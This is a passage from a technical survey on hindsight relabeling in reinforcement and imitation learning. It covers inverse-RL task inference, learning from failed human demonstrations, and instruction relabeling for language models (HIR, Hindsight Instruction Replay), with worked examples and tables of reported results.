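A past attempt can't be rerun without the robot, so Chuck and colleagues train a model to predict each object's next state with any of the other objects removed. The model learns from recordings in which different objects are absent. If removing an object makes the observed outcome much less likely, they count that as an interaction between the two objects. Their relabeling method then favours attempts in which the robot's actions affected the target object. They report that it needed as little as a quarter of the data on tasks that include pushing blocks, air hockey and a simulated kitchen.

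An interaction test shows that the robot did something to the object, but not that it did so acceptably, so the swing that spills the coffee would pass.

### Inferring the task from the attempt

The cost c could also be part of the command. One person may want the cup quickly and not mind a spill, while another may want none spilled. The program then has to decide which of these tasks a recorded swing is a good example of, and the cup's final position isn't enough to decide this. Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, treat this as *inverse reinforcement learning*, inferring from behaviour what reward the agent was pursuing.

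Write ψ for a task and R_ψ(τ) for the total reward, or return, of attempt τ on that task. Eysenbach and colleagues use a standard model in which an agent is exponentially more likely to produce attempts with higher returns:

p(τ | ψ) = physics(τ) · exp(R_ψ(τ)) / Z(ψ)

Here physics(τ) is the probability of the starting state multiplied by the probabilities of all the transitions. Z(ψ) is the number that makes the probabilities for task ψ add up to 1. Its logarithm, the *log-normalizer*, is large when many attempts earn a high return, so it measures how easy or generously rewarded the task is.

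Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability of each task after seeing the attempt. The physics is the same for every task and cancels, which leaves

q(ψ | τ) ∝ p(ψ) · exp(R_ψ(τ) − log Z(ψ))

where p(ψ) is how common the task is. Relabeling then means drawing a new task from q.

Suppose an attempt has a return of 5 on a hard task (delivering the cup without a spill) and 8 on an easy one (getting the cup off the shelf). The log-normalizer is 2 for the hard task and 7 for the easy one, and the two tasks are equally common.

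| Task | Return | Log-normalizer | Difference | Weight | Weight without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver without a spill | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Get off the shelf | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The weights are e³ ≈ 20.1 and e¹ ≈ 2.7, each divided by their sum. Without the correction, the program would label the attempt "get off the shelf" 95 percent of the time and do the same with most other attempts, because nearly every attempt scores well on an easy task. The correction makes it pick the task on which this attempt scores unusually well compared with other attempts.

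Ordinary goal relabeling is a special case. Let each task be a goal state g, with a reward of 0 at every step except that the agent gets minus infinity if it is anywhere other than g at the last step. The return is then 0 for the state where the attempt ended and minus infinity for every other goal. Since exp(0) = 1 and exp(−∞) = 0, only the final state keeps any weight:

q(g | τ) = 1 if g = s_T, and 0 otherwise

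The log-normalizers make no difference because only one goal is left to choose. The derivation also shows that ordinary relabeling assumes the agent cared only about where the attempt ended. Eysenbach and colleagues remark that this kind of reward is "rarely the metric of success that we actually care about".

They also prove that relabeling with q brings the combined distribution of tasks and attempts at least as close to the ideal one as the original labels did. This is because keeping the original labels is one of the options, and q is the best of them. But better-matched labels don't guarantee a better policy, as the two-action example showed.

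The weights also depend only on how the tasks compare with each other. An attempt with differences of −10 and −12 gets the same weights as the one in the table, 0.88 and 0.12, although it is a bad example of both tasks. A Q-function can still learn from this attempt because the program recomputes the rewards, which stay low, whereas cloning would copy the bad attempt.

### How well the inferred labels work

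In practice, the replay buffer holds single transitions, so Eysenbach and colleagues replace the return with a Q-value and estimate the log-normalizer from other transitions in the same training batch. They take the candidate tasks from the commands in that batch, so they relabel only with tasks that had already been commanded, whereas HER can use any goal the agent reached. Their method also needs no goal map, because it only has to compute an attempt's reward on each candidate task.

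In a small grid world, the data consist of two paths that cross, one from A to B and one from C to D. Labeling each path with its final state teaches the agent to get from A to B. Inverse reinforcement learning also labels the first steps from A as a good start toward D. Q-learning reached every goal with these labels, but only some of them with the final-state labels.

On six simulated tasks, including a walking robot and a finger that turns a knob, agents learned at least as fast with the inferred labels as with labels from the final state, a later state or a random choice. When the researchers made success much rarer on two of the tasks, only agents using the inferred labels made progress. The comparison is somewhat unfair to HER, because the researchers' version of "future" relabeling chose only among the next four states, while the original can choose any later state in the attempt.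 Random labels were also competitive once the researchers tuned the number of training updates.

The method's clearest advantage is on tasks that ordinary relabeling can't handle. In one, a two-legged walker received commands that set the relative importance of speed, torso height, foot position and effort. It learned faster with the inferred labels than with random labels or none.

Eysenbach and colleagues also tested cloning on demonstrations whose task labels they had removed. Inferring the labels before cloning gave much higher rewards than cloning everything without labels. To test the correction for easy tasks, they added a constant to the rewards of one task. The constant had no effect when they used the correction, but without it the program gave that task's label to too many attempts and performance dropped sharply.

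An early version relabeled every transition and often learned less than an agent with no relabeling, so a later version kept the original command on half of the data. The suspected reason is that the agent needs those failures as examples of what doesn't work. HER had a similar problem when it kept too few commanded goals.

### Comparing an attempt with earlier ones

Li, Pinto and Abbeel (2020), in *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning*, correct for easy tasks in a more direct way. Their program draws random candidate tasks and computes the attempt's return on each. It then computes the returns of N earlier attempts on the same tasks and picks the task on which the new attempt beats the largest share of them:

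share(τ, ψ) = (number of earlier attempts τ_i with R_ψ(τ) ≥ R_ψ(τ_i)) / N

A return of 5 stands out more when no earlier attempt scored above 3 than a return of 8 does when most scored 9. To break ties, the program uses the difference between the attempt's return and the current policy's expected return on the task. A version that needs less computation uses only this difference.

Li and colleagues built tasks in which how the agent reaches the goal matters. In one, a point moves across a plane, and each command gives the positions of a goal and an obstacle, along with the relative importance of reaching the goal, avoiding the obstacle and saving energy. The point can pass through the obstacle, so moving the obstacle changes only the reward, not the physics.

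HER can relabel only the goal's position here, so the obstacle stays where the original command put it, and a curved path may look like a wasteful way to reach the new goal. Li and colleagues' method also chooses a new position for the obstacle. It tends to put the obstacle inside the curve, where a straight path would have come too close to it, so the detour becomes a good example of avoiding an obstacle.

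They compared the methods on five tasks, including this one and a version of it for a robot arm, with ten training runs each. On all five, both versions of their method learned faster and reached higher rewards than no relabeling or random relabeling. Both versions also did better than HER on the two tasks where HER applies. In a separate test, they checked whether each method could recover the original command from an attempt by a fully trained policy. Comparing the attempt with earlier ones came fairly close, while picking the task with the highest return did poorly.

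For the cup, this method would label a swing with a task that penalizes spills only lightly, because a swing does better than most carries on such a task. This has the same effect as adding the spill to the goal map. But the program can choose only from the tasks the designer lists. If every listed task forbids spills, each swing still gets one of those labels, and a cloning method would learn to spill on tasks that forbid it.

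### States that satisfy many goals

When a state satisfies several goals, the formula from inverse reinforcement learning leaves more than one to choose from. The missed hockey shot put the puck two metres right of the net and also on the right half of the rink. Both goals have a return of 0, so their weights depend on p(g)/Z(g). If the right half is 50 times as easy to hit and the coach names both goals equally often, the program picks "two metres right" 98 percent of the time. The formula favours the goal that is harder to reach. This is useful if the coach cares about precision, but if she only wants the puck on the right half, the robot gets few examples labelled with that goal.

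Matthews and colleagues, whose all-goals network does not require this choice, built their benchmark from Craftax, a survival game that generates a new world for each attempt. The agent never sees the same state twice, so a full state would be useless as a goal. They instead use goals such as holding five pieces of wood, standing next to a furnace or reaching a certain dungeon level. The program can check all of these from what the agent observes.

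On the full game, with 512 goals, adding HER to a standard Q-learning method helped only slightly. The all-goals network did much better overall, but often did worse on easy goals. Matthews and colleagues think it did worse on those because it has to compute values for all 512 goals when the agent needs them for only one. The best results came from using the all-goals network to teach a second network that receives the commanded goal as an input.

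These results don't prove that HER failed because a state can satisfy several goals. States can also satisfy several goals in a simpler version of the game with 136 goals, where Q-learning with HER did better than the all-goals network alone. The number of goals and their difficulty probably matter more.

Training on all 512 goals also doesn't make any one goal's description more complete. An agent told to hold five pieces of wood succeeds whether it is standing next to a furnace or the monster at the end of the game.

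## Failed human demonstrations: the goal reached and the goal intended

When an agent misses its goal, the program still has the command on file. When a person misses, the goal may exist only in her head. Suppose somebody pushes a block along a table to show a robot where it belongs. The table has two marks, at 0 and 20 cm, and the block stops at 6 cm. The robot can use this demonstration in three ways:

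| Use of the demonstration | Lesson from the block at 6 cm | What the robot throws away | What it assumes about the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A success at the state reached | this push gets a block to 6 cm | which mark she wanted | she took an efficient route to 6 cm |
| Evidence of an intended goal | the block probably belongs at 0 cm | the push as an example of how to move a block | she aimed at one of the marks, and her errors follow a known pattern |
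| An example of what not to do | do not repeat this push | what the push did achieve | she failed, but came close enough that a success is nearby |

### Relabeling an expert

Hindsight relabeling treats the push as a success for the goal of 6 cm. *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning* (Ding, Phielipp and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to expert demonstrations. Like GCSL, its method adds training examples whose goals are states reached later in the same demonstration.

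An expert's attempts make better examples than an agent's own. Ding and colleagues assume that each demonstration takes roughly the fastest route to its goal. Any part of a fastest route is also the fastest route between its endpoints, because a shortcut there would have shortened the whole route. The expert's actions are therefore also the right ones for reaching the states in between. A random policy may have wandered in circles between the same two states, and an agent trained to clone its actions would learn to wander too.

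The argument applies to passing through a state, not to stopping there. A hand that sweeps past 6 cm on its way to 20 cm shows how to reach 6 cm quickly, but not how to leave a block there. If the task requires stopping, the goal has to include speed as well as position.

Ding and colleagues tested relabeling on four simulated tasks: crossing four connected rooms, pushing a block, picking up a block and placing it, and stacking two blocks. They used 20 demonstrations per task and measured the share of possible goals that the trained policy could reach. Relabeling improved cloning on all four tasks. In the four-room task, the policy cloned without relabeling failed to reach many places that the expert had walked through.

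Relabeling the demonstrations also sped up two methods that combine demonstrations with HER. One adds cloning to HER. The other, goalGAIL, trains a discriminator, a second network that distinguishes the expert's moves from the agent's, and rewards the agent for moves that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The discriminator can classify a move using only the states before and after it, so goalGAIL can learn from recordings without actions, such as those in which a person moves the robot's arm by hand.

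The researchers then added noise to the expert's actions and replaced 10 to 50 percent of them with random ones, depending on the task. Adding cloning to HER now gave almost no improvement over HER alone, while goalGAIL still benefited from the demonstrations. Ding and colleagues suggest that a discriminator can reward any move in the right direction, whereas cloning trains the policy to copy the exact action.

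These tests are only indirect evidence about people who fail, because the careless expert was an optimal policy with artificial errors. How well relabeling works for a human failure probably depends on where the mistake occurred. A person who pushed the block straight toward 0 cm and let go too early still took an efficient route to 6 cm. But if she first pushed it to 15 cm and then changed her mind, cloning would teach the robot the detour.

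### Learning from play

In *Learning Latent Plans from Play* (2019), Lynch, Khansari and colleagues assigned no goals. They let people operate a simulated robot arm by remote control and play with whatever interested them at a desk with a sliding door, a drawer, a block and three buttons that switched lights on. They then cut random windows of about a second from the recordings and trained a policy to imitate the actions in each window, with its last observation as the goal.

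People at play tend to press a button if they see one, rather than move at random. Lynch and colleagues found that, for the same collection time, play data covered 14.4 times as much of the space of possible interactions as random exploration, and 4.2 times as much as demonstrations of 18 set tasks. A random policy rarely grasps a drawer handle, so relabeling its attempts gives few examples of open drawers.

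A person can reach the same goal in different ways, which makes her actions harder to clone. She might place a ball in a cup, toss it in or bounce it in, and a policy that receives only the goal has to cover all three. Lynch and colleagues' main method, Play-LMP, therefore compresses each window into a short list of numbers, a *latent plan*, and gives it to the policy along with the goal. At test time, another network proposes a plan from the current state and the goal. The later method *PLATO* (2022) replaces the random windows with stretches of play in which the robot interacts with an object, so a plan can cover a longer action.

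Lynch and colleagues compared one Play-LMP policy with 18 specialists, each cloned from 100 demonstrations of a single task. When all of them received the exact positions of the objects, the average success rates were:

| Training data | Success on the 18 tasks |
|---|---|
| About 7 hours of play | 85.5% |
| 30 minutes of play | 71.8% |
| 1.5 hours of demonstrations, split among 18 specialists | 70.3% |

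The 15-point lead partly reflects the larger amount of play. With 30 minutes of play the two approaches are nearly tied, which is still a good result for a single policy trained without task labels. But each specialist was trained on only about five minutes of data, and all the tests took place at the desk where people had played.

Lynch and colleagues assume that a player pictures a goal before she acts. The program ignores that goal, since a window that starts and ends at random usually stops partway through what she was doing. This does little harm if users will later show the robot a picture of the state they want, because they could choose any state. Losing her goal would be a serious problem if the robot had to finish what she had started.

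### What toddlers copy from a failed attempt

Young children can work out what an adult was trying to do. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested forty 18-month-olds with five objects he had built for the study, so no child could have seen them before. One was a dumbbell that came apart when pulled hard. Another was a box with a button that the adult could press with a stick.

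Some children watched an adult fail three times with each object. His hand slipped off the dumbbell, or the stick came down to the left of the button, then to the right, then above it. He showed no disappointment in his words or expression. The children then had 20 seconds with the object.

| What the children saw | Intended acts the children performed, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Three failed attempts per object | 4.0 |
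| Three successful attempts per object | 3.8 |
| The adult handling the objects without trying the act | 1.0 |
| No demonstration | 1.2 |

The children who saw only failures did as well as those who saw successes, weren't significantly slower, and didn't find the act by trial and error. They could have copied the failures, because nine of the ten children who saw the adult handle the objects aimlessly copied at least one of his arbitrary movements. A relabeling program would have labeled the stick's misses as successes at touching the box beside the button.

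In a second experiment, 60 other children watched either a person or a mechanical device fail to pull the dumbbell apart. The device's pincers gripped the ends and slipped off much as fingers would. Of the children who watched the person, 60 percent then pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10 percent of those who watched the device. The movements alone were therefore not enough to suggest the goal, and the children seem to have needed a person to attribute it to.

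Meltzoff leaves open whether the children attributed an intention to the adult's mind or only understood that human actions have goals. The adult also missed on purpose, so the children inferred a goal he was only pretending to have.

### Computing the intended goal

A robot can make a similar inference with Bayes' rule. Suppose that the two marks are equally likely beforehand and that the person's hand error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 cm. If she aims at mark g, the probability density of the block stopping at x is proportional to

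exp(−(x − g)² / (2 · 5²))

For x = 6, this gives exp(−0.72) = 0.487 if she aimed at 0 cm and exp(−3.92) = 0.020 if she aimed at 20 cm. The probability that she wanted 0 cm is therefore

0.487 / (0.487 + 0.020) = 0.96

Hindsight relabeling records "6 cm" and gives no weight to either mark. The inverse reinforcement learning approach can reproduce both answers, depending on the reward it assumes. With an all-or-nothing reward, it yields "6 cm". With a reward that falls with the squared distance, it gives the mark at 0 cm a weight of 0.96.

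The robot can keep "6 cm" as the label for the push and pursue "0 cm" with whatever it has learned about pushing. It should not clone the push under the label "0 cm", because the same push would again take the block to 6 cm. Meltzoff's results also show that children can know the goal without being able to reach it. Fitting a plastic square over a peg strained the children's dexterity, so only half of those who had seen failures managed it, and only four of the ten who had seen successes.

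The 0.96 probability for the 0 cm mark depends on three assumptions. The first is that the person was aiming at one of the two marks. If she was aiming at a scratch on the table at 8 cm, the robot would still assign 0.96 to the 0 cm mark. The second is that people choose the two marks equally often. If they choose the 20 cm mark nine times as often, the probability of the 0 cm mark falls to 0.73. The third is that her errors are equally likely in either direction. If she pushes from the left and friction stops her blocks 14 cm short on average, attempts at 20 cm would end at 6 cm on average, and the probability of the 20 cm mark rises above 0.999.

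A person may also execute every movement perfectly and still fail because she did not think far enough ahead. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, give the example of an agent in a maze that wants a blue gem behind locked doors. It needs two keys from the bottom of the maze, but it uses its only key on the first door to get closer to the gem and is then stuck. Relabeling would treat this as a successful attempt to reach the place where the agent got stuck. Some earlier plan-recognition methods can't explain an irreversible mistake because they assume that the agent can always reach its goal.

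Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead model a planner with limited patience. It searches for a plan until it has examined a random number of states, carries out the best partial plan it has found, and then searches again. The probability of a goal g, if the observer sees all states and actions exactly, is

P(g | attempt) ∝ P(g) · Σ over plans of Π_t P(p_t | s_t, p_{t−1}, g) · P(a_t | s_t, p_t) · P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

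Here p_t is the agent's plan at step t. The factors after the sum are the probabilities that an agent with goal g would form this plan, take this action and end up in this state. A short-sighted plan can be fairly probable given the intended goal, so a failed attempt can still be good evidence for that goal.

There are too many possible plans to add up, so the program keeps a limited number of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. It extends them as it sees more actions and gives more weight to those that predict what it observes. In the maze, it identified the blue gem as the goal after the agent used its key on the wrong door. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that their method was more accurate than Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, often with orders of magnitude less computation. But the program needs a model of the world's rules and a list of possible goals, which are easier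 to supply for a maze with keys than for a kitchen.

### Avoiding what the person did

If somebody tells the robot that the demonstration failed, it can try something else. Grollman and Billard (2011), in *Donut as I do*, treat a failed demonstration as "an example of what not to do". The title is a pun on "do not". In EPFL's own account of the work, *When robots learn from our mistakes*, the doughnut's hole is the mistake, and the robot looks for a solution in the dough around it.

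Grollman and Billard (2012), in *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, give the details. At each position of the arm, the program estimates the average speed μ of the failed attempts and how much they varied. When it explores as widely as it can, it gives a new speed v the probability density

p(v) = 2 · N(v | μ, σ²) − N(v | μ, (σ/2)²)

where N(v | μ, σ²) is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Subtracting the narrow distribution from twice the wide one leaves a density of zero at μ and a peak on either side. With μ = 50 cm per second and σ = 10, the most probable new speeds are about 40 and 60.

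The program explores this widely only where the person's attempts differed a lot. There it keeps away from their average, but where the attempts were nearly identical, it stays close to them. Grollman and Billard assume that a person is unsure about the parts of a movement that she varies and right about the parts that she repeats. If she makes the same mistake every time, the robot tends to copy it.

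A real robot used the method on two tasks, flipping a foam block so that it stood on end and launching a ball into a basket with a small catapult. The robot was given two failed human attempts, and during its own attempts it was told only that it had not yet succeeded. On average, it first succeeded after 4.2 attempts at flipping and 6.7 at launching. Both tasks required the robot to control only one joint.

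The method did much worse when it had more numbers to choose. Grollman and Billard asked six people to find the right settings for simulated tasks, including minigolf, and then gave their failed attempts to the program. The table has one row per person and shows how many tries the program needed on one of the harder tasks, which had a single correct setting.

| Person's failed attempts | Search around all attempts | Same, but avoid each attempt | Search around the last attempt |
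|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3,356 | 6,547 | 335 |
| 8 | 13,000 | 274,418 | 64,756 |
| 18 | 1,061 | 759 | 420 |
| 33 | 446 | 135 | 51 |
| 29 | 60 | 59 | 198 |
| 9 | 147 | 80 | 45 |

Avoiding the failures helped for four of the six people, but searching near the last attempt did better for five of them. People had improved with practice, so their last attempt was more informative than the places where they had failed. Ruling out a small region around each failure leaves nearly all the other settings to search, especially when there are several numbers to choose. In the block example, knowing that 6 cm is wrong gives the robot no reason to try 3 cm before 9 cm.

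A failed human attempt can still be a much better starting point than no demonstration. In *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems*, Rai, de Chambrier and Billard used a version of the method to teach a robot to play ping-pong. The robot learned faster from failed demonstrations than with a random strategy.

If the robot also has successful demonstrations, it can compare the two. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, describes a method by Shiarlis and colleagues (2016) called inverse reinforcement learning from failure. It summarizes each attempt by a set of features, such as average speed or distance from people. Standard maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning looks for the most random policy whose average features match those of the successes. Shiarlis and colleagues keep this requirement and change what the program maximizes:

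H(π) + Σ_k w_k · z_k − (λ/2) · ‖w‖²

H(π) measures how random the policy is, z_k is the difference between the policy and the failures on feature k, and w_k is a learned weight. The middle term favours policies that differ from the failures, and the last term keeps the weights from growing too large. *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adapts the method to neural networks. Someone still has to sort the attempts into successes and failures, and the designer has to choose features that distinguish the two.

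### Relabeling the attempt and penalizing the miss

HER trains on each attempt under both the original goal and a goal the attempt reached, but GCSL leaves out the original goal. *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) adds it back in a method called GCSL-NF, where NF stands for "negative feedback".

Their network estimates p(s, a, g), the chance that taking action a in state s will lead to goal g, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The program trains it with two losses. The first uses a relabeled goal g′ that the attempt reached:

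L₊ = average of [ H(p(s_t, a_t, g′), 1) + α · Σ_a H(p(s_t, a, g′), 0) ]

Here H(x, y) = −y log x − (1 − y) log(1 − x), which is smallest when the estimate x equals the target y. The left term raises the estimate for the recorded action, and the right term, weighted by α, holds down the estimates for all actions so that they don't all drift upward. The second loss uses the original goal g:

L_o = average of [ γ^(T−t) · H(p(s_t, a_t, g), sim(s_T, g)) ]

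The target sim(s_T, g) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how close the final state came to the original goal. The total loss is L₊ + L_o.

Suppose the agent's command was "0 cm", its block stopped at 6 cm, and the similarity is 0.3. If the network gave the push a 0.8 chance of reaching 0 cm, H is 1.19. Training lowers that estimate toward 0.3, where H reaches its minimum of 0.61, while L₊ raises the estimated chance that the same push reaches 6 cm. A near miss has a similarity close to 1, so it counts almost as a success. The factor γ^(T−t) assigns less blame to early actions, which makes sense when a person acts correctly until her hand slips at the end.

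The program also has to learn to measure similarity. It trains another network to distinguish pairs of states that lie within a few steps of each other in the same attempt from pairs that are further apart or come from different attempts. Two points on opposite sides of a wall then count as far apart even if they are centimetres from each other.

Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues compared GCSL-NF with GCSL, HER and other methods on simulated navigation and pushing tasks, with five training runs each. GCSL-NF matched or beat the others on the five tasks with a fixed list of actions, and only GCSL-NF reliably learned to push an object in that group. On a standard robot-arm pushing task, GCSL and HER failed to learn. HER had nearly solved a similar task in 2017, so its failure may be due more to the training time or settings than to a limit of the method.

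Two other tests show more clearly what the second loss adds. On a task with an obstacle, GCSL-NF did better with both losses than with either alone. The agent got stuck when it trained only on relabeled goals and improved slowly when it trained only on the original ones. In the other test, the researchers first trained each policy to move right whatever the goal. GCSL never recovered, because every drift to the right was relabeled as a success at reaching a goal on the right. GCSL-NF recovered almost completely. A DQN-based version of HER did not, even though it also learns from misses, so keeping the original goal isn't always enough.

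All of these attempts came from agents, and the program had access to every command. Applying GCSL-NF to human demonstrations would require knowing what each person had been trying to do.

### Stated goals, unstated goals and careless people

If the person said "I'm putting it on the 0 cm mark", the robot doesn't need to infer her goal. It can store the push as a success for the 6 cm goal and a failure for the 0 cm goal, and learn from both with HER or GCSL-NF. With plain cloning, it can use only the success.

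If she said nothing, the robot can't treat the push as a mistake, because a block at 6 cm is a failure only if she wanted it elsewhere. The choice between relabeling and inference then depends on the robot's job. If it will later take commands for any position, it can relabel the push and ignore what she wanted, as Lynch and colleagues did with play. But a robot that has to put the block where she wanted it needs to infer her goal, and it should ask her if the possible goals are about equally likely.

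Carelessness weakens both approaches. A careless route is a poor example to clone, so a Q-function or a discriminator is a safer way to learn from it. Careless aim also makes the goal harder to infer. For the block at 6 cm, the probability of the 0 cm mark depends on the hand error as follows:

| Standard deviation of the hand error | Probability that she wanted 0 cm |
|---|---|
| 5 cm | 0.96 |
| 10 cm | 0.69 |
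| 20 cm | 0.55 |

A robot that assumes a person's error is 5 cm when it is actually 20 cm will be far too confident in its estimate of the goal she intended. If she tries several times, the robot can estimate her error from how widely the attempts scatter.

The worst case is a person who had no goal. Suppose she bumps the block with her elbow and it stops at 50 cm. A robot that considers only the two marks will assign almost all the probability to the 20 cm mark, because an attempt at 0 cm is even less likely to end at 50 cm. Adding accidents to the list of explanations fixes this. If an accident is as likely beforehand as either goal and can leave the block anywhere on a one-metre stretch of table, the robot will correctly attribute the block at 50 cm to an accident. It will still give the 0 cm mark a probability of 0.77 when the block stops at 6 cm.

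## Rewriting the instruction after a language model's failed answer

A robot can measure where a block stopped, but a language model gets its goal as a sentence, and many sentences are true of the same failed answer. Researchers have tried labels that mark an answer as wrong, describe the specific error (such as giving 22 instead of 26), or list which requirements the answer met and missed (such as having the two paragraphs requested but not the capital letters). A model can learn much more from some of these kinds of label than from others.

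### One round of HIR

The version of HIR that Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested in 2023 uses the label "wrong". It repeats four steps:

1. The program gives the model a question with the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem". It picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers.
2. The program compares the final answer with an answer key.
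3. If the answer is right, the program keeps the instruction. Otherwise it replaces the instruction with "Generate a wrong answer to this problem".
4. The program trains the model on the collected examples for ten passes, then samples new answers.

This is like labeling a missed hockey shot "miss the net" instead of "two metres right". The first label is true, but it applies to every miss. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also suggest more specific labels, such as a percentile, but they tested only the pair above.

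HIR generates every answer from the same instruction, so it avoids the averaging over goals that can harm GCSL. When the instruction is to answer correctly, cloning the right answers is ordinary success conditioning. *Filtered imitation*, one of the baselines, does only this and discards the wrong answers, so comparing it with HIR tests whether keeping them helps.

### Three losses

HIR's total loss has three parts:

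L = L_supervised + α · L_contrastive + β · L_entropy

with α = 1 and β = 0.001 in the experiments. The supervised part clones the recorded answer under its new instruction. The program also cuts answers at random points and trains the model to write the rest, with an instruction that fits the rest.

The contrastive part compares examples within a training batch. Write P_ik for the log-probability of answer i under the question and instruction of example k. Then

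L_contrastive = −Σ_i log [ exp(P_ii) / Σ_k exp(P_ik) ]

Suppose a batch contains the same question under both instructions, and the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.6 when told to be wrong and 0.5 when told to be correct. The fraction for that answer is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5) = 0.55. Training can increase it by raising the 0.6 or lowering the 0.5, and lowering the 0.5 makes the model less likely to give the wrong answer when told to be correct. If the other examples in the batch are about different questions, though, the model mostly learns which answer belongs to which question.

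The entropy part penalizes the model for becoming too certain, which keeps the sampled answers varied.

### Results on twelve reasoning tasks

Zhang, Liu and colleagues took FLAN-T5-large, a language model that was small even in 2023, and trained it on 80 percent of the questions in each of 12 reasoning tasks from the BigBench collection. They used the remaining questions for testing. The table gives accuracy in percent. In the tracking tasks, people swap balls several times and the model has to say who ends up with which ball.

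| Method | Average of 12 tasks | Tracking 5 objects | Tracking 7 objects | Word sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.8 | 15.6 | 6.6 | 1.1 |
| PPO | 34.7 | 15.6 | 6.3 | 1.1 |
| Filtered imitation | 56.2 | 15.6 | 10.0 | 3.4 |
| Supervised training on the answer key | 64.1 | 17.0 | 13.4 | 24.7 |
| HIR | 67.7 | 61.2 | 42.6 | 3.4 |

HIR beat filtered imitation by about 11 points and PPO by about 33. The paper's introduction gives similar margins but swaps the two baselines, which would make PPO the stronger one.

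About three quarters of HIR's lead over filtered imitation comes from three tasks: the two tracking tasks in the table and one about recognizing geometric shapes. On the other nine tasks, the lead averages 4 points. Both methods used the same code and settings, so the comparison is fair evidence that keeping the failures helped.

It is less clear why they helped. Supervised training on the answer key stayed close to guessing on the two tracking tasks, although the key contains everything that HIR's right-or-wrong feedback reveals and more. HIR's lead there therefore can't come from knowing more about the right answers. The way it trains is a likelier explanation, and the ablations, in which the researchers removed one component at a time, also suggest this:

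| Version of HIR | Geometric shapes | Logical deduction, 3 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| Without cutting answers | 86.1 | 75.0 |
| Without the entropy loss | 47.2 | 48.3 |
| Without label smoothing | 84.7 | 23.3 |

Label smoothing, a common setting unrelated to relabeling, reserves part of the target probability for words the model did not write. Without it, the model did worse on logical deduction than before training (33.3). The ablations keep the contrastive loss, so they don't test the part of HIR that can most directly turn a wrong answer into information about right ones.

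The scores may also vary a lot between runs. A smaller version of the same model scored 68.3 on tracking seven objects, while the larger one scored 42.6.

### What "wrong" can teach about "right"

A wrong answer is most informative when there are few alternatives. Suppose a question has three options and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If it learns that the first option is wrong, and uses this when instructed to answer correctly, the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. Ruling out a second option would leave only the correct one.

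In word sorting, the model has to write a list of words in alphabetical order. Ten words have 3,628,800 possible orders, so ruling one out gives almost no information about the correct one. The untrained model was right 1.1 percent of the time, so it would already follow an instruction to give a wrong answer almost every time. Cloning its wrong answers under that instruction multiplies the probability of each by 1/0.989, an increase of about 1 percent.

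HIR ended at 3.4 percent on this task, the same as filtered imitation, and the smaller model's score fell from 1.3 to 0.5 percent. Supervised training reached 24.7 percent because the answer key gives the right order. On the other task without answer options, counting objects in a list, HIR scored 65.0 percent and filtered imitation 56.7. A count has few plausible values, so a wrong answer rules out a larger share of them.

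Even with few alternatives, the supervised loss alone doesn't teach the model to apply what it learned under one instruction to the opposite one. It raises the probability of a wrong answer when the instruction asks for a wrong answer, but it could also raise that probability when the instruction asks for a correct one, because both instructions use the same network and nearly the same words. The model has to treat the two instructions as opposites, either because it already understands them that way or because the contrastive loss separates them.

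### Deleting the constraints that an answer missed

A more specific label describes what the answer did achieve. *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses such labels for instructions with many separate requirements. Its method, Hindsight Instruction Replay, is different from HIR despite the similar name.

Each training instruction consists of a task and at least five constraints, such as a word limit, a format or a style. A program tests the constraints that can be checked with simple rules, and another language model judges the rest. If only a perfect answer earns a reward, rewards are rare. A model with an independent 60 percent chance of meeting each of seven constraints meets all seven less than 3 percent of the time. Rewarding the share of constraints met gives more frequent feedback, but two answers that fail on different constraints can get the same score.

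Hindsight Instruction Replay keeps the all-or-nothing reward and changes the instruction. Suppose a user asks for a critique in two labeled paragraphs, all in capital letters, and the model writes the two labeled paragraphs but not in all capitals. The program deletes the constraint about capitals and stores the same text as a success for the shorter instruction. It also keeps the text as a failure for the original instruction, as HER does.

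The researchers show that the relabeled part of the training objective then has the form

α · π(y | q′) − β · π(y | q)

where y is the answer, q the original instruction, q′ the shorter one, and α and β are positive. Training makes the text more likely under q′ and less likely under q. Since the two instructions differ only in the demand for capitals, the model can work out which words of the instruction it had neglected. HIR's pair of instructions differs in a single word too, but that word gives no hint of what was wrong with the answer.

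The model wrote its answer in response to the original instruction q, so training it on that answer under the rewritten instruction q′ is off-policy. The program corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its current probability under q′ to its probability under q when the model wrote it. The program stops raising a token's probability once this ratio is too large.

For every instruction, the model writes six answers and the program replays two that failed. Early in training, the program favours answers the model was uncertain about, and later those that met more of the constraints. The table gives accuracy averaged from the paper's separate scores on seven instruction-following benchmarks, where an answer counts only if it meets every constraint.

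| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 52.5 | 61.2 |
| Reward for meeting all constraints | 50.7 | 57.5 | 65.9 |
| Reward for the share of constraints met | 51.4 | 58.3 | 66.6 |
| Replay of random failures | 53.2 | 60.9 | 68.0 |
| Replay of selected failures | 55.0 | 61.9 | 69.0 |

At least half of the gain over the share-based reward comes from replay itself, and the rest from choosing which failures to replay. Scores on three tests of mathematics and general knowledge stayed within 3 points of their starting values.

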